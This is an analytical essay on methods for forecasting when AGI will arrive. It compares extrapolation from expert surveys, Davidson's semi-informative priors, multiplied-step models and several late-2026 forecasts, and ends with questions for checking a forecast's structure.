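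The measurement is also open to some doubt, since METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz complained that forecasters should have updated months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

His complaint has some force. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. AI Futures moved its dates earlier three times, first in April, then slightly in August (as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes), and then substantially in November. This could be chance, but it could also mean that the group was reacting too slowly to new evidence.

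A revision can also hide a change of endpoint. In April, according to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate, without any change in measured progress. Publishing the effect of each change separately helps readers see this.

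Forecasters as a group have recently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results depend on how progress is measured, though. By Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI, the AI 2027 scenario predicted far faster progress than occurred.

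### Hanson's experts in hindsight

Eighteen months is a short test. The researchers Hanson questioned from 2012 onwards allow a longer one, because Hanson recorded each person's field and the date of each answer. Three of the fields are easy to recognise in today's AI:

| Field | Distance covered in the previous 20 years | Straight-line position in 2026 | Straight-line arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
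| Natural language (Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 33% | 2093 |
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 8.5% | 2392 |
| Robotic grasping (Dollar, 2014) | under 1% | under 1.6% | after 3990 |

AI is far more than a third of the way to human level in language. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on the AGI Score in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters, which have to read and weigh written evidence, now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions. They probably still trail the best humans on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. But Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. AI is close to human level on most language tasks but still falls short on some.

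Mitchell studied analogy partly through letter puzzles, such as what ijk should change to if abc changes to abd. Language models could solve most such puzzles by 2023. Analogy also matters in research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) credits AI with a superhuman capacity to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He thinks this helped it produce hundreds of important mathematical results, including the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He also quotes Ord's reservation that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. AI is therefore at or above human level at finding analogies that solve a given problem, but well below it at deciding which problems to pose.

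Grasping is the furthest behind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that within a year AI would control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Robots evidently can't do this yet, but 1.6% seems too low for a field that might be a year away from it.

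Straight-line forecasts failed in all three fields. For language, assuming steady exponential growth instead is enough to fix the forecast. If the field stood at 1% of human level in 1993, covering 20% of the remaining distance brought it to 20.8% by 2013. That gives a growth rate g of 0.152, at which the field reaches human level in 2024. Cardie's estimate of the position was good, and the error came from adding equal amounts each year on a scale where progress multiplies.

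The same repair is not enough for the other two, at least with similar starting points. If analogy stood at 1% of human level in 1992, steady growth would reach human level only in 2044. To reach it by 2026, g had to rise from 0.089 before Mitchell's answer to 0.20 after it. If grasping stood at 0.1% in 1994 and 1.1% in 2014, its g was 0.12 over that period, and reaching human level in 2027 would require a g of 0.35 after 2014.

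However, nobody asked for estimates of the starting points, and if they were lower, we don't need to assume that growth accelerated. If analogy started at 0.1%, it reaches human level in 2027 at an unchanged rate. Grasping would have had to start at about 0.001% for an unchanged rate to fit. We can't tell a low start from a rising growth rate by hindsight alone.

The experts' remarks about pace favour a rising rate. Mitchell saw no acceleration in 2012, but Dollar did in 2014. The last three people to comment on pace, in 2015 and 2016, all said that their fields had sped up in the previous two to five years. Hanson's straight line assumed a constant rate, so it left out the acceleration these experts reported.

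The experts' judgement of position is harder to blame. If growth in grasping had stayed at 0.12, robots would have needed to be at 21% of human level in 2014 to reach 100% in 2027. Dollar's estimate would then have been too low by a factor of about twenty, even though anyone in the field could see how well robots grasped objects.

### A forecast without a position

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson tried to avoid judging the present position at all. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who hears once a year how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI does not exist yet. He then asked how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive by 2036.

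Davidson treated each year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. A classic rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success after n failures at 1 / (n + 2). That gives 50% for the very first year of AI research and 91% for the first ten, which is absurd. Davidson replaced the 2 with a larger number, X:

chance of AGI next year = 1 / (X + n)

X represents how hard AGI seemed before anyone had tried to build it. Davidson looked at ambitious technologies that scientists had tried to build and at inventions that had transformed work, and favoured values from 100 to 1,000. With X at 300 and 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance of success in 2021 was 1 in 364. The chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 was 16/379, or 4%. Laplace's original rule gives 20% for the same period.

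A trial can also be a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, or in the compute behind the largest system, instead of a year. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials, and the central estimate rose to 8% using research and 15% using compute. Davidson gave 30% weight to each of the three versions and 10% to AGI being impossible. The combined estimate was about 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%.

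If we count percentage increases in compute, each doubling has about the same chance of being the one that produces AGI. This is similar to the logarithmic spread of positions recommended earlier for someone who knows only the bounds.

The method is useful because it quantifies how much past failure should lower the forecast. If 2026 ends without AGI, six more years of failure will have lowered the calendar-year estimate for the following year only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI less than a 5% chance by 2036 on this evidence must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

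The method ignores what AI can do, so the calendar-year rule gives the same answer whether the best AI of 2026 solves famous mathematical problems or can't add. Davidson acknowledged this omission and thought it made the near-term estimates too high, because the systems of 2021 were so far from AGI. By 2026, the omission makes those estimates too low. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the method is also unsuitable when we know what fraction of the way to AGI we have come.

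Davidson meant the 8% as a starting point for people with further evidence. In odds, 8% is 0.087 to 1. Suppose someone judges that the progress since 2021 was ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 0.87 to 1, or a chance of 47%. The factor of ten is invented, and choosing a real one requires the same judgement about position and growth that the method was meant to avoid.

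### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), took nearly the opposite approach and listed every step that has to succeed. They set a demanding endpoint, AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, on a large scale and at human cost or less. They gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

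| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
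| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

A single path can't represent most of this. An AI could reach position 1 on a test of mental ability and still cost too much to replace workers, or lack a body to do physical work. The chain also makes it easy to see where people disagree. The first five steps multiply to 1.1%, so the forecast would be no higher than that even if every war, pandemic and law were removed. Someone convinced by the progress since 2023 that the first two steps are certain would still get only 1.7%. Raising the cost step to 80% as well gives 8.3%. That step depends on the brain's computing power, and published estimates of that differ enormously.

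Multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede this but argue that the method is fair if it leaves out no alternative routes and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. They say they met both conditions. For instance, they assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does.

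The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. Each step on its own then has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. The correct answer is 17%, because each success makes it more likely that AGI is easy, so the later steps deserve probabilities close to 90%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised some of their figures for this reason, but a reader can't easily tell whether they raised them enough.

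### Forecasts from late 2026

We can work backward from any forecast date to the present positions and growth rates that would produce it. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's advances in mathematics changed his mind, because he thinks AI research rewards the same persistent search through well-defined problems.

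Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. A third forecast comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026) reports that LEAP defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks for at most five times the human cost. The panel's median, from a survey in April and May, was 2050.

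The table shows the steady yearly growth that each date requires, counting from December 2026 to the start of 2030 or the middle of 2040 and 2050:

| Forecast | Wait in years | Growth from 1% | Growth from 10% | Growth from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, by 2030 | 3.1 | 342% | 110% | 47% |
| Erdil, 2040 | 13.6 | 40% | 18% | 9% |
| LEAP panel, 2050 | 23.6 | 22% | 10% | 5% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because their endpoints differ. Still, if two people both put AI at 10% today, one could hold Patel's view and the other Erdil's just by disagreeing about growth. Two people who put AI at 1% and 30% could also agree on Patel's date while disagreeing about almost everything else.

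Tying a forecast to a measured scale is more revealing. In METR's latest update, time horizons are about a working week and grow tenfold a year. If that growth continued, they would reach about 25 working years by Patel's date, which is a defensible endpoint, and 800 billion working years by Erdil's. Erdil must therefore expect the trend to slow sharply, or regard time horizon as a poor measure of progress towards full automation.

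Erdil told Patel that he differs from Kokotajlo because he doubts that AI can keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. From a present position of 10%, AGI arriving by the start of 2029 requires growth of about 200% a year, while arriving at Erdil's median date requires 18%. Two scenarios, one with an intelligence explosion and a more likely one without, fit such different growth rates better than a single best guess with a margin of error.

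Erdil has also changed his forecast a lot. In a 2025 interview, Patel asked him why the full automation of remote work should take another 30 years. If AI starts at 10%, a 30-year wait means growth of 8% a year. Moving the forecast to 2040 is equivalent to raising that rate to 18%, or to keeping it at 8% and deciding that AI is already at 35%.

Others expect AGI sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, according to Inc. Russia. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these extrapolations use the same recent data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

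The shortest forecast, "AGI 2027", is the hardest to check. It ends the list of predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and scored the previous ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. But Lee points out that this prediction comes with no definition of AGI, so nobody can say in advance what would make it wrong.

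### Errors in the structure

Critics of a forecast usually question its numbers more often than its equations, although wrong equations can do more damage. Another entry in the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered made this case about models of catastrophe from AI. The standard model multiplied the probabilities of a fixed series of events. The entry kept that series but let other events happen first, such as an unrelated catastrophe or a solution to the AI control problem, and the estimated risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

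The model's structure also determines which outcome looks unlikely. A forecaster who lists steps that must all succeed for AGI to arrive will find AGI improbable, but the same forecaster would find prevention improbable after listing steps that must all succeed for people to prevent it.

The two-input model is just as sensitive to the assumption about how growth changes over time. Suppose AI is 10% of the way to AGI and its position is now growing at 50% a year. If that percentage rate holds, AI reaches AGI in 5.7 years. If AI instead gains the same amount every year, it takes 22 years, and if growth accelerates with e at 0.3, it takes 4.1 years. By comparison, a 10% error in the growth rate g moves the 5.7-year forecast by about half a year.

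A modeller can guard against this by running the same inputs through at least two structures and publishing both dates. Readers can do much of the checking themselves with six questions:

1. What exactly counts as full AGI, and did the modeller decide this before seeing the latest results?
2. Does the scale have a true zero, and has progress on it really grown by a steady percentage?
3. What evidence supports the lowest position, and how far does the median move if that floor is ten times lower?
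4. Which years does the growth rate come from, and what is it without the most recent AI system?
5. Do the position and the growth rate share any data, and if so, did the modeller draw them together?
6. Does growth speed up or slow down in the model, what evidence sets the amount, and what is the date if e is zero?
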